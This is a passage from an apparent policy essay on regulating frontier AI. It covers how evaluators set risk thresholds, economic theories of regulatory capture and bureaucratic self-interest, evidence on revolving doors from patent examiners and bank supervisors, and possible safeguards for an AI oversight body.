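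Before running any tests, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and what frequency is unreasonable. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while OpenAI's was thousands. If she chooses 50 deaths, she might then borrow the HSE's frequency limit of once in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year.

Now she has to connect that frequency to something she can measure. Consider only deliberate attacks. The yearly frequency of catastrophes that the model causes is roughly

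N × s × u,

where N is the number of serious attackers who try to use the model each year, s is the chance that one of them gets past its safeguards, and u is how much the model's help then raises the chance that the attack succeeds. Suppose that N is 20 and u is 1%. The frequency is 20 × s × 0.01, or 0.2 × s, and it stays under 0.0002 only if s is at most 0.1%. As before, showing that takes about 3,000 trials without a single failure.

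| Attackers a year (N) | Added chance of success (u) | Highest acceptable s | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1% | about 300 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

These values of N and u are invented, and much of the difficulty is that hers would be little better. Intelligence agencies might help her estimate N, and experiments with volunteers might help her estimate u, though no ethical experiment would let the volunteers finish. The pass mark changes a hundredfold between the first row and the last, and the legislature's phrase doesn't help her choose a row. Each trial also has to represent a determined attacker's whole campaign over weeks or months, so nobody will run 3,000 of them.

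In practice she would use a substitute measure, such as whether the model helps novices complete some of the steps towards a weapon better than a search engine does. She would pick a score that counts as worrying and report "pass" or "fail". A "pass" would mean only that the model scored below her threshold on a test she chose, but the legislature would read it as "no unreasonable catastrophic risk".

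A better statute would take some of these choices away from the evaluator. Legislators can define how many deaths make a catastrophe, which baseline to measure a model against, and what frequency is tolerable, even if only roughly. Above all, they can decide whether a model may be released when the tests are inconclusive, as they usually will be for the rarest and worst harms. An inconclusive result keeps the model off the market if the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, but allows its release if the evaluator must show that the risk is above it.

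## The self-interested regulator as a model

However carefully a legislature drafts a statute, officials still have to decide which tests are adequate and how to handle borderline results. In economists' self-interest models, regulators make these decisions to advance their own income, career, budget or political support, and they protect the public only when that happens to help them. Each of the several models of this kind predicts different mistakes.

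### Stigler and the well-organised few

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known version of this model in *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971). He claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now cite the article for the idea of regulatory capture, meaning industry influence that turns a regulator's decisions against the public interest. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, say the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

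He assumed that politicians need votes and money, that firms want profits, and that voters learn about an issue only if learning is worth the trouble. Suppose a rule is worth $10 million to each of five firms and costs each of 300 million people one dollar. The firms gain $50 million and the public loses $300 million, so informed voters would reject it. But few people would spend the evening it takes to find out about the rule just to save a dollar.

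The firms also find it easier to organise. Any one of them could pay for a $4 million lobbying campaign alone and still come out $6 million ahead. To match that sum, 4 million people on the other side would each have to give the entire dollar they hope to save, and each would do better to let the others pay. Stigler took this part of the argument from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). A legislator who turns down ten industries will face ten well-funded campaigns, and the people he saved a few dollars won't notice.

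Stigler thought firms would seldom ask the state for cash, because newcomers would enter the industry and share it. They would rather have the state keep newcomers out. Since the Civil Aeronautics Board was created in 1938, for example, it had not let any new trunk airline start up.

Stigler thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, so the biggest firms don't always win. When the US government set oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%. An organised group of customers can also block regulation that an industry wants. Veterinarians got their licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had good reason to resist paying more.

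Stigler admitted that his statistical results on licensing were "not robust". Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' theory of capture the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. Later tests, covered in the next section, have had mixed results.

### Peltzman's compromise

Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman kept the selfish regulator but dropped the idea of a single winner. His *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) describes a regulator who sets an industry's price to maximise political support, M(p, π), where p is the price (not a probability, as it was earlier) and π is the industry's profit. Higher prices reduce support because they annoy consumers, while higher profits increase it because producers are grateful. Profit rises with price up to the monopoly price, then falls because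 the industry loses too many customers.

The regulator keeps raising the price until one more dollar on it gains as much support from producers as it loses from consumers:

(support per unit of profit) × (extra profit from a higher price) = (support lost from a higher price).

If consumers object at all to higher prices, the right-hand side is positive. A slightly higher price would then still increase profit, so the regulator's chosen price is below the monopoly level. Suppose the product costs nothing to make and buyers take 20 − p units, so profit is p × (20 − p). The regulator gains one unit of support for each unit of profit and loses ten for each dollar added to the price.

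| Price | Industry profit | Regulator's net support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (competitive) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 10 (monopoly) | 100 | 0 |

The regulator picks 5. Serving only the public would leave him no better off than serving only the industry. Full capture would make sense only if consumers didn't react to price at all.

For frontier AI, we can replace the price with the strictness of the rules, s. Unlike a higher price, stricter rules win support from worried voters and reduce developers' profits through compliance costs. Suppose profit is 100 − s² and each unit of strictness earns k units of public support. The regulator maximises 100 − s² + ks, so he chooses s = k/2. If k is 2 in a year when few people are thinking about AI, he sets strictness at 1. If a frightening incident then raises k to 16, he sets it at 8.

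That formula does not include how dangerous the models are. The danger affects the rules only if voters notice it, and voters are bad at noticing it. Unlike prices, which shoppers see on every receipt, the attacks that safeguards prevent are invisible. We should therefore expect AI rules to lag behind the risk for long periods and then overshoot.

The public is also split, because users who lose a useful tool dislike strict rules as much as developers do. Established developers may gain from the first increases in strictness if these hurt smaller rivals more, in which case they won't resist the regulator until the rules become expensive.

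### Budgets, careers and coalitions

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, William Niskanen (1968) described a different sort of official, the head of a bureau who wants a larger budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power and the ability to change things all grow with the budget, so even a public-spirited official would want more. The bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a total sum, take it or leave it, rather than selling its work piece by piece. It can therefore keep expanding until the programme is worth only just what it costs.

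Niskanen's numerical example works well with safety evaluations. Suppose the first evaluation in a year is worth $200,000 to the legislature and each further one is worth $1,000 less. The average cost is $75,000 plus $250 per evaluation. Niskanen's benchmark, the output of a competitive industry, would be 100 evaluations, with the last one worth $100,000. The programme would then cost $10 million and be worth $15 million. A budget-maximising bureau would perform about 167 evaluations, which would cost $19.4 million and be worth the same amount. The last one would cost $158,000 and be worth $33,000, and the extra evaluations would use up the entire $5 million net benefit.

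This result depends on a legislature that can't choose how many units to buy. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, showed that it also requires a bureau able to extract the full value of every unit from its sponsor. Miller and Moe likewise found that how the legislature chooses to oversee the bureau matters more than the bureau's desire for a larger budget. The objection is weaker where only the bureau understands its own costs, as could easily happen with AI testing. Still, the American evaluator's budget of $10 million a year suggests that it doesn't dictate terms to Congress.

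The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, can influence individual officials even if no one offers a bribe. If an official could earn $800,000 a year more at a developer and would expect to stay there for three years, a lenient decision that raises her chance of an offer by five percentage points is worth $120,000 to her on average. The same prospect could also make her tougher, because firms pay for people who understand complicated rules and have shown that they can find problems. Which effect is stronger depends on whether developers hire for friendliness or for skill.

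An official who plans to stay in her job worries about being blamed. If she releases a dangerous model, everyone will know she approved it, but if she blocks a safe one, the people who would have benefited may never find out. This changes the decision threshold from the first section, B / (B + L). Suppose the public thinks a wrongful release is 4 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, which gives a threshold of 20%. For her own career it may be 99 times as bad, so she uses 1%, and at a 5% probability of danger she blocks a model that the public would want released. An official hoping for a job at the developer might regard the two errors as equally bad and use 50%.

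Victims of delay do sometimes organise. In 1988, AIDS activists took over the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to protest slow drug approvals. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* uses this episode to introduce Peltzman's work on the hidden costs of regulation. The activists knew that they were affected and what they were waiting for, but most people who would have benefited from a blocked AI model wouldn't know that they had missed out.

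The economist Bruce Yandle added a coalition of groups that support the same regulation for different reasons. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied the respectable argument, and the two groups didn't have to conspire or even like each other. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and large developers would be the bootleggers.

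The expected result is a rule with high fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small firms. A $20 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 50% for one that earns $40 million. Useful rules can also burden small firms more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from Peltzman. One is the FDA's requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily. The other is the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, after which many small banks disappeared. But legislators can also write rules that favor small firms. California's frontier AI law puts its main duties on large developers, which looks more like the generous quotas for small oil refiners than like a barrier to entry.

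| Model | What the official protects | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | support from the best-organised group | rules that favour established firms |
| Peltzman | support from every side | strictness that follows public attention, not risk |
| Niskanen | the agency's budget | growth beyond what the work is worth |
| Career concern, planning to leave | a job in industry | leniency, or toughness for show |
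| Career concern, planning to stay | the present job | excessive caution |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | a coalition of campaigners and large firms | barriers to entry |

With this many models to choose from, a critic can explain nearly any decision after it is made. Fear of blame would explain the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, and capture would explain its withdrawal eighteen days later. An official sincerely changing his mind after seeing a better classifier would also explain the withdrawal. A self-interest model becomes evidence against an agency only if someone predicts beforehand which error will occur and who will make it.

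### Officials who care about the outcome

Most people who take a job in AI safety testing could earn more elsewhere, so money is unlikely to be their main motive. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007), Canice Prendergast modelled officials who care about what happens to the people they deal with, and reached the odd conclusion that an agency should often hire biased staff.

An official has to find out whether a client deserves some benefit, and finding out takes effort that her boss can't see. She will work harder if she cares about the result. A 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* argues that whether she should be biased for or against the client depends on whether the client gains from an accurate decision. A heart patient wants surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him will try hard to get the diagnosis right. A tax cheat gains from an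 inspector's mistakes, so an inspector who likes taxpayers has little reason to investigate, and the tax office does better with a suspicious one.

Clients are better off with a careless official if they can complain to get harmful mistakes corrected and keep quiet about mistakes in their favor. A shopper, for example, points out being given too little change but may not mention being given too much.

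A developer seeking approval for a model is often in this position. Suppose release is worth 10 to the developer whether or not the model is safe. If the evaluator wrongly blocks a safe model, the developer appeals and has a 60% chance of getting the mistake corrected. If she wrongly approves a dangerous one, nobody complains, and the chance of correction is only 20%. With a more careful evaluator, the developer would avoid uncorrected wrongful refusals, a gain of 10 × 0.4 = 4, but lose uncorrected wrongful approvals, a loss of 10 × 0.8 = 8. The net loss is 4, so the developer prefers a careless evaluator. An evaluator who wishes the developer well will therefore not work hard, and the agency should hire someone who distrusts developers. Heavy liability for disasters would change this, because a developer that had to pay for the damage would also want to know if its model was dangerous.

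Prendergast's agency, however, knows what a correct decision is and regards the two kinds of error as equally bad. The public does not agree on either point for frontier AI. People who put the threshold at 1% will see a suspicious evaluator as diligent, while people who put it at 20% will think she is imposing her own values on them. In Prendergast's model, the investigator's boss can see whatever she finds and make the decision himself. A real evaluator also chooses which tests to run and when to stop, so her bias affects the evidence before anyone else sees it. Hiring for bias is easier to defend if the agency sends a second investigator with the opposite bias to examine the same AI model and has someone else decide.

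An agency may not get the staff it wants. In Prendergast's model, when applicants' views differ widely and the agency can't detect them, it attracts people from both extremes. Some join to do what the agency wants, some join to obstruct it, and moderates stay away. An AI regulator might attract both people who expect a catastrophe and people who think such fears are silly and hope to restrain their colleagues. Where the public disagrees about values, it will also disagree about which group is obstructive.

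The draft concedes that if people care only about outcomes, a pacifist should enlist in wartime, because he would kill fewer people than whoever took his place. Real pacifists mostly refuse because they don't want to be involved. For the same reason, a researcher who thinks a model should never be released may refuse to work for the body that approves it.

Higher pay for officials, the obvious remedy for the revolving door, also attracts people who only want the money. In Prendergast's model, a raise can therefore lower the staff's average effort, unless wages are high enough to attract applicants of every kind.

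### The models in arguments about AI

Several features of frontier AI are warning signs under these models. A handful of developers can organise more easily than an industry of thousands. Few people can test a frontier model competently, and developers can pay them far more than a government can. Evaluators also depend on developers for access. To settle the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised to help the government's testers. That help was probably useful to both sides, but it gives the testers a reason not to quarrel with the company.

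The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses Stigler and Yandle to argue against new public regulation. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but objects that their warnings make it politically easier for legislators to support rules that burden the large developers' competitors. It thinks the large developers have a motive to want such rules because the market is still open: the lead has passed among five or six companies, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. It would rely on insurers, voluntary standards bodies and competing private certifiers, who would lose business if their assurances proved worthless.

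This seems too optimistic about the certifiers. Customers can punish a lax certifier only if they can tell it is lax, and they will care only if they bear the harm. Most of the people killed by an engineered pathogen would not be customers of the developer or its certifier. The institute cites credit-rating agencies as a model, but those agencies also took payment from the companies whose securities they rated, and before 2008 they gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities.

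Steven Callander, a Stanford political economist, starts from much the same theory but favours having a regulator. In *Regulating AI* (2025), he argues that governments mostly learn what harm a technology does by watching people use it, but the industry gains political strength as it grows, so by the time officials know what to do, they may be too weak to do it. Early developers can also lobby for technical standards that shut out rivals with different approaches. He suggests creating a dedicated agency early, before the industry can stop it. He recognises that the industry might capture the agency, so he thinks its powers and staffing matter a good deal.

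Callander wants clear jurisdiction because firms facing several overlapping agencies will seek out the friendliest. Niskanen wanted agencies to compete so that the legislature could see what the work really costs. Both concerns are reasonable, but Niskanen's applies to testing models and Callander's to blocking them. Several evaluators could test the same model and compare results and costs without letting its developer choose which regulator can block it.

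In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) is also sceptical of approval before release, but his reasons have little to do with selfish officials. He worries about the self-interest of countries, which will break any agreement that puts them at a military disadvantage. He adds that a bank can't escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. He would still let government examiners see developers' test results and incident reports, and require fixes.

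No self-interest model can show by itself that a new regulator would do more harm than good. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) makes this point about Stigler's argument, from which people are tempted to conclude that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. If officials act in their own interest, so do the legislators who would set the limits on risk instead, the companies that would otherwise regulate themselves, the private certifiers, and the think tanks and campaigners who need donors. Comparing these arrangements fairly means assuming the same motives everywhere and finding the arrangement in which selfish people do the least damage.

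Stigler's own remedy runs into this difficulty. He thought it pointless to preach to regulators who favoured the railways, and wanted to reward regulators "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". But legislators would have to change the rewards, and in his theory they are the ones selling the favours.

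## How regulators behave when interest and duty conflict

A self-interest model predicts that officials will bend their decisions when they benefit from it. To test that prediction, a researcher needs thousands of similar decisions, the name of the official behind each one, and some assurance that officials didn't pick their own cases. Few agencies produce such records. The US patent office and US bank supervisors do, but their records support different conclusions about the prediction.

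### Patent examiners and their future employers

Many examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office leave after a few years to join the law firms that file patent applications, so examiners spend much of their time judging the work of firms that might hire them. After about two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them. They then used the patent office's lists of licensed practitioners to see which examiners later joined which firms. The office assigns applications within each specialised unit more or less at random, so examiners can't choose easy cases from firms they like.

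Patent examiners who left for a law firm had granted that firm 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they granted other firms. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for how generous each examiner was and how successful each firm was overall.

This could still be innocent, since an examiner might admire a firm's applications, approve them on their merits and then apply for a job there. So Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that the examiner could have joined but didn't. People care a lot about a job's location, so a firm near the eventual employer was probably an option too.

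| Firm that filed the application | Extra grants, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The examiner's future employer | 8.5 to 11.9 |
| Another firm in the same ZIP code | 4.2 to 7.5 |
| A firm elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 |

The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms were hiring many examiners and faded in recessions. Examiners tended to find jobs near their old universities, and those who would later leave were more generous to firms near those universities. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. Examiners had chosen their universities before they decided any applications, so good applications can't have caused the leavers' preference for nearby firms. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers drew 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, as one would expect if the examiners had applied a lower standard.

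This is the best evidence that the revolving door biases decisions, but it doesn't show that anyone struck a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding, or just a habit of being nice to people you may work with, would produce the same pattern. They also didn't measure how the revolving door benefits the patent office. The prospect of a law-firm job may attract better graduates and make them work harder, so they warn against using their result to argue for restricting where examiners work next.

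### Bank supervisors who take turns

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses an even better natural experiment, which Congress created by accident. To spare state-chartered banks two inspections a year, a 1994 law let state and federal supervisors alternate, inspecting every year, or every eighteen months for small banks. Both applied the same rules and rated each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (critical). Because the calendar determined which supervisor inspected a bank, neither could have systematically been assigned the worse banks.

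Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors issued 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that left a bank rated 3 or worse. State supervisors issued more of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to fall in years when federal supervisors examined it and partly recover in years when state supervisors did. Federal and state ratings differed most on the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

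Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment was the best predictor of leniency among state bank supervisors. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider. Supervisors were also more lenient in states that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners. They were tougher in states where more examiners went on to jobs in finance, the opposite of what we would expect if officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Measures of public corruption in each state didn't predict leniency either.

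The rotation separates the supervisor's effect from the bank's condition very convincingly. It helps much less with identifying motives, because unemployment and training budgets, unlike supervisors, weren't assigned on a fixed schedule. Agarwal and colleagues also used the share of examiners who moved into finance both as a sign of skill and as a test of the revolving door. If skill made examiners tougher and the hope of a job made them softer, the measured effect of that share would be only the difference between the two. The study also explains only the gap between state and federal supervisors, which wouldn't reveal leniency toward future employers if both groups were equally lenient.

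A state supervisor who spares a weak bank during a recession isn't obviously failing in his duty. He may be counting the jobs that a closure would destroy, while his federal colleague thinks mainly about the banking system. In the terms of the release decision, they assign different losses to the same two errors. Leniency was nevertheless associated with later trouble. A bank whose past state and federal ratings differed by one standard deviation more was 40% more likely to become a problem bank later, although Agarwal and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove the leniency was the cause.

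An AI regulator with a mandate to promote its country's industry would face the same conflict as the state supervisor. Its staff could be honest and still go easy on domestic developers whenever the economy looked weak.

### Comments on draft rules

American agencies must publish most draft rules and invite comments before finishing them. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes agencies then made. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments.

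When an agency changes a proposed rule in the way a manufacturer asked, it may have been captured, or it may have taken good advice. A manufacturer knows what a new valve costs and can attach the engineering report, while a worried citizen may only be able to write that safety matters. An agency that followed the best evidence would therefore often side with the manufacturer. To distinguish capture from good advice, someone would have to judge whether each change improved the rule, and commenters on opposite sides would disagree about that.

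Sending more comments doesn't seem to correct the imbalance. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord found little evidence that mass public pressure campaigns change rules. He acknowledges that campaigners may choose which rules to target based on their chances of success, which would make any effect harder to detect. Lobbying coalitions did better when they enlisted members of Congress, but legislators mostly sided with business-led coalitions. A company can also influence a rule before there is a draft to comment on, or prevent the draft from appearing, and a study of public comments would miss both.

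### Evidence against the simple version

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used CVs from a professional networking site to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. More people left regulation for banking when enforcement was intense, and more people also entered regulation then. If officials traded leniency for jobs, banks would be expected to hire the most supervisors from places and times where supervision was lax. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern fits "regulatory schooling" better than an exchange of favours. Under this explanation, banks need people who understand the rules when supervisors get strict, and people learn those rules by working at an agency.

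The data cover regulators' moves between jobs, not their decisions. A supervisor who was strict with nine banks and lenient with a tenth, which then hired her, would look like someone hired for her expertise. Expertise can also create a selfish incentive, since an official who plans to sell her knowledge of the rules benefits if they are complicated.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases over misstated accounts. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC tended to hire the lawyers who had been harsher, as measured by outcomes such as how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant.

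A talented lawyer will win bigger recoveries and get better job offers even if she never thinks about the offers, so a link between the two doesn't show that ambition made anyone tougher. It also doesn't show how lawyers treated the clients of a particular future employer, which is the comparison that mattered for patents.

The patent and SEC findings are compatible because the two kinds of work differ in visibility. Winning in court shows a lawyer's skill publicly. A routine patent grant does nothing for the examiner's reputation, and her supervisor, who has her own quota to meet, usually signs it without much thought. AI evaluators do both kinds of work. Finding a jailbreak that everyone else missed is good for an evaluator's career. But nobody sees the decision that 300 attempts are enough, and an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to stop there.

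Some agencies have helped to abolish their own powers. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk studied airlines, trucking and telephones in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). In Stigler's account, the Civil Aeronautics Board consistently protected the airlines. But in the late 1970s, under John Robson and then the economist Alfred Kahn, it began allowing lower fares and more competition, and it then supported the law that closed it at the end of 1984. The Interstate Commerce Commission loosened its control of trucking even though the trucking companies and the Teamsters union, both rich and well organised, objected. Derthick and Quirk attributed much of the change to the ideas of economists, who had argued for years that these rules raised prices for no good reason and eventually convinced commissioners and politicians.

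Regulators who supported reducing their own agencies' powers are hard to reconcile with the view that officials protect their budgets or serve the best-organised group. But presidents had appointed reformers on purpose, so the cases may be better evidence about selection than about how officials change once in office. Kahn's career also didn't suffer, since he became President Carter's adviser on inflation. Peltzman later argued that regulation had stopped earning the airlines much profit, so they had less to defend, though he admitted that trucking fitted his theory badly. Derthick and Quirk also chose industries where reform had succeeded, while many other agencies kept their powers.

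In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, Daniel Carpenter argued that the agency acts to protect its reputation among scientists, doctors, legislators and patients, a motive somewhere between selfishness and duty. The agency's authority rested for decades on the memory of Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who held up the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 while it was causing severe birth defects abroad. Like an official who fears blame, the agency prefers to wait, because its reputation is at stake and an approval is hard to take back. It waits less when organised patients and journalists make the delay embarrassing.

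An official who cares about patients and one who cares about looking careful will usually do the same thing. They differ when one part of the job is easier for outsiders to see than another. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA deadlines for drug reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems after approval. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, the agency was reviewing some drugs less thoroughly to protect its record of meeting deadlines, which anyone could check. An AI evaluator that must report within thirty days would face the same temptation.

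### What is known about AI

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI officials. The existing work describes how companies try to influence policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024 and mostly about the United States. The interviewers showed each expert a list of channels for industry influence and asked which ones mattered.

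| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and measures policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people in industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The revolving door isn't among these six. The experts worried mostly about companies getting weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory is better known for predicting rules that keep competitors out. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

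Diagnosing regulatory capture requires an agreed idea of the public interest, but the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who prioritizes innovation and someone who prioritizes safety could watch the same lobbying campaign succeed and disagree about whether capture had occurred.

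Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), sorted the ways companies can capture regulation into 27 mechanisms in five categories, then found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common categories were shaping public debate and getting around existing law. The latter includes contentious interpretations of copyright and privacy law, so a company that trains a model on disputed material would count as an instance of capture even if it had no contact with regulators. They call regulatory capture an emergency but say they did not try to measure how much of it occurs.

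Interviews and press accounts can establish that a channel of influence exists and that people use it, but not how much it changes decisions. Fifteen experts may name agenda-setting because it is powerful or because it is easy to notice. Reporters can only write about the meetings they hear of, and even a hundred articles about lobbying don't show what the rules would have been without it.

It may be a long time before anyone can detect this kind of bias in an AI oversight body. Suppose that a body approves 63% of applications, as the patent office did, and that some of its staff approve applications from future employers 8.5 percentage points more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need roughly 470 decisions by the biased staff and as many by the others. A body that made 30 release decisions a year would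 take more than thirty years to produce them. Its designers will have to choose safeguards without knowing whether its staff need them.

### Designing for knaves

In his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume wrote that in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" with no aim but his private interest. He didn't think that most people were knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be false as a description and still be right for politics. He explained that honour restrains people who act alone but works badly in groups, because a man who serves his faction's interest can count on its approval whatever outsiders think. Pessimistic design is insurance against dishonest officials, even though the precautions will prove unnecessary if the officials are honest.

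Philip Pettit argued in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996) that designing institutions to guard against knaves may do more harm than it seems to. Most officials, he thought, do their jobs without calculating what they gain from each decision. When they are surrounded by rewards and penalties strong enough to control a knave, they learn to calculate. They also learn that nobody trusts them, and those who resent this may do the minimum or unite against their inspectors.

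He recommended screening before sanctioning. Screening means choosing people who are likely to care about the job and removing options that might tempt them. Sanctions should then support people who already behave well, for example by giving them credit among colleagues they respect. Heavy penalties are held in reserve for the few who turn out to be knaves.

Pettit's argument depends on motivation crowding-out, the weakening of a person's sense of duty by rewards, penalties or signs of distrust. The best-known evidence comes from the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, which the government was considering in 1993 as the site of a nuclear waste facility. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed about 300 residents for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), and 50.8% said they would accept the facility. When the same people were asked whether they would accept it if parliament also paid every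 resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, support fell to 24.6%. Those who refused were then offered more, and only one changed his mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee checked whether the offer of money had made people think the store was more dangerous, and found that it hadn't. They concluded that the residents had been willing to do something for their country and were no longer willing once they were offered money for it.

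But this was a survey answer. In 1994, after the developer had offered the village compensation, Wolfenschiessen voted for the project, and voters in the surrounding canton blocked it a year later. People who object to compensation as a bribe in an interview may feel differently once they have had time to think about the money.

Even if the survey result is right, officials differ from the villagers in important ways. The villagers were considering a sacrifice they didn't owe anyone, while an official is already paid to do her duty. She knows the rules before she accepts the job, and they apply to all her colleagues, so they aren't an accusation against her. Judges have to step aside from cases that involve their relatives, and few of them seem to care less about justice as a result. The Swiss offer also paid people for doing the right thing, whereas a rule against joining a firm you have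 just inspected removes a financial reward for doing the wrong thing. It's hard to see how such a rule would make officials feel they were selling their honesty.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of distrust directly in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One student chose how many of her 120 points to give to another, who received double that amount. The recipient could first require her to give at least 10. Students gave about 17.5 points on average when the minimum was imposed and about 23 when it was not. This experiment is closer to an official's position because one person controls another's effort. However, when other researchers repeated it, the effect was often weaker, and control usually did more good than harm.

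The previous section described a model in which higher wages attract people who only want the money. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested this in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013). When the Mexican government was recruiting staff for poor regions, it advertised the same job at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and no worse on a questionnaire about public service. The questionnaire is imperfect evidence of character because the applicants wanted the job, but the study does cover officials rather than villagers.

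Crowding-out occurs in some settings, but there is little sign that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules cause it. The risk of crowding-out is a better argument against paying evaluators for particular results. A bonus for each flaw found would encourage evaluators to report trivial flaws, and might convince a conscientious evaluator that anything without a bonus is not their responsibility.

### Safeguards for an AI body

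An AI oversight body should prefer safeguards that restrain dishonest officials without making honest ones behave worse. Four safeguards come reasonably close. Their main drawback is a loss of expertise, which such a body most needs to keep.

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before joining a firm they regulated. It removes a dishonest official's reward for favoring the firm, without disadvantaging honest officials until they leave. Sheila Bair, who ran the federal deposit insurer during the 2008 financial crisis, wanted bank regulators barred for life from working for the institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Amit Seru, who worked on both bank studies above, doubted that the revolving door was the main problem.

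Agencies already find it hard to keep people. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, and that the best educated left soonest. A temporary ban on moving to industry could make this worse. Suppose an engineer plans to spend three years at an AI evaluator and then earn $800,000 a year more at a developer. A one-year wait would cost her up to $800,000, or about $267,000 for each year of public service, so she might reasonably go straight to the developer. The people who would accept these terms are those with no prospects in industry and those who refuse on principle to work there, and the second group would bring strong opinions to the job.

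Narrowing the ban to the developer whose model an evaluator tested helps less than one would hope. Patent examiners gave other nearby firms at least half the favour they gave their eventual employer, because they didn't yet know who would hire them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator might later work for any of them, but a ban that covers them all covers most of the good jobs in the field. A better compromise is to apply the wider ban only to the few people who decide on releases or sign off the tests, and to keep paying them while it lasts.

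Higher pay, by contrast, adds expertise. It narrows the gap with industry salaries that tempts a self-interested official, and it lets an honest one stay without feeling that her family is subsidising the government. On a fixed budget, it also means fewer staff. If a skilled evaluator cost $400,000 a year, the American evaluation body's entire $10 million would pay for 25, with nothing left for computers. No public salary will match a developer's, so higher pay can reduce the temptation but not remove it.

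A cheaper safeguard is disclosure. Officials would declare their investments, report any conversation about a job as soon as it began, and step aside from decisions about the models of any company involved. Wei and colleagues recommend reviews of this kind, with special training for the ethics offices that carry them out, since an ethics officer who has never heard of a developer's cloud-computing partner won't notice a conflict involving that partner. These rules give honest officials little to resent and benefit those who value their colleagues' good opinion.

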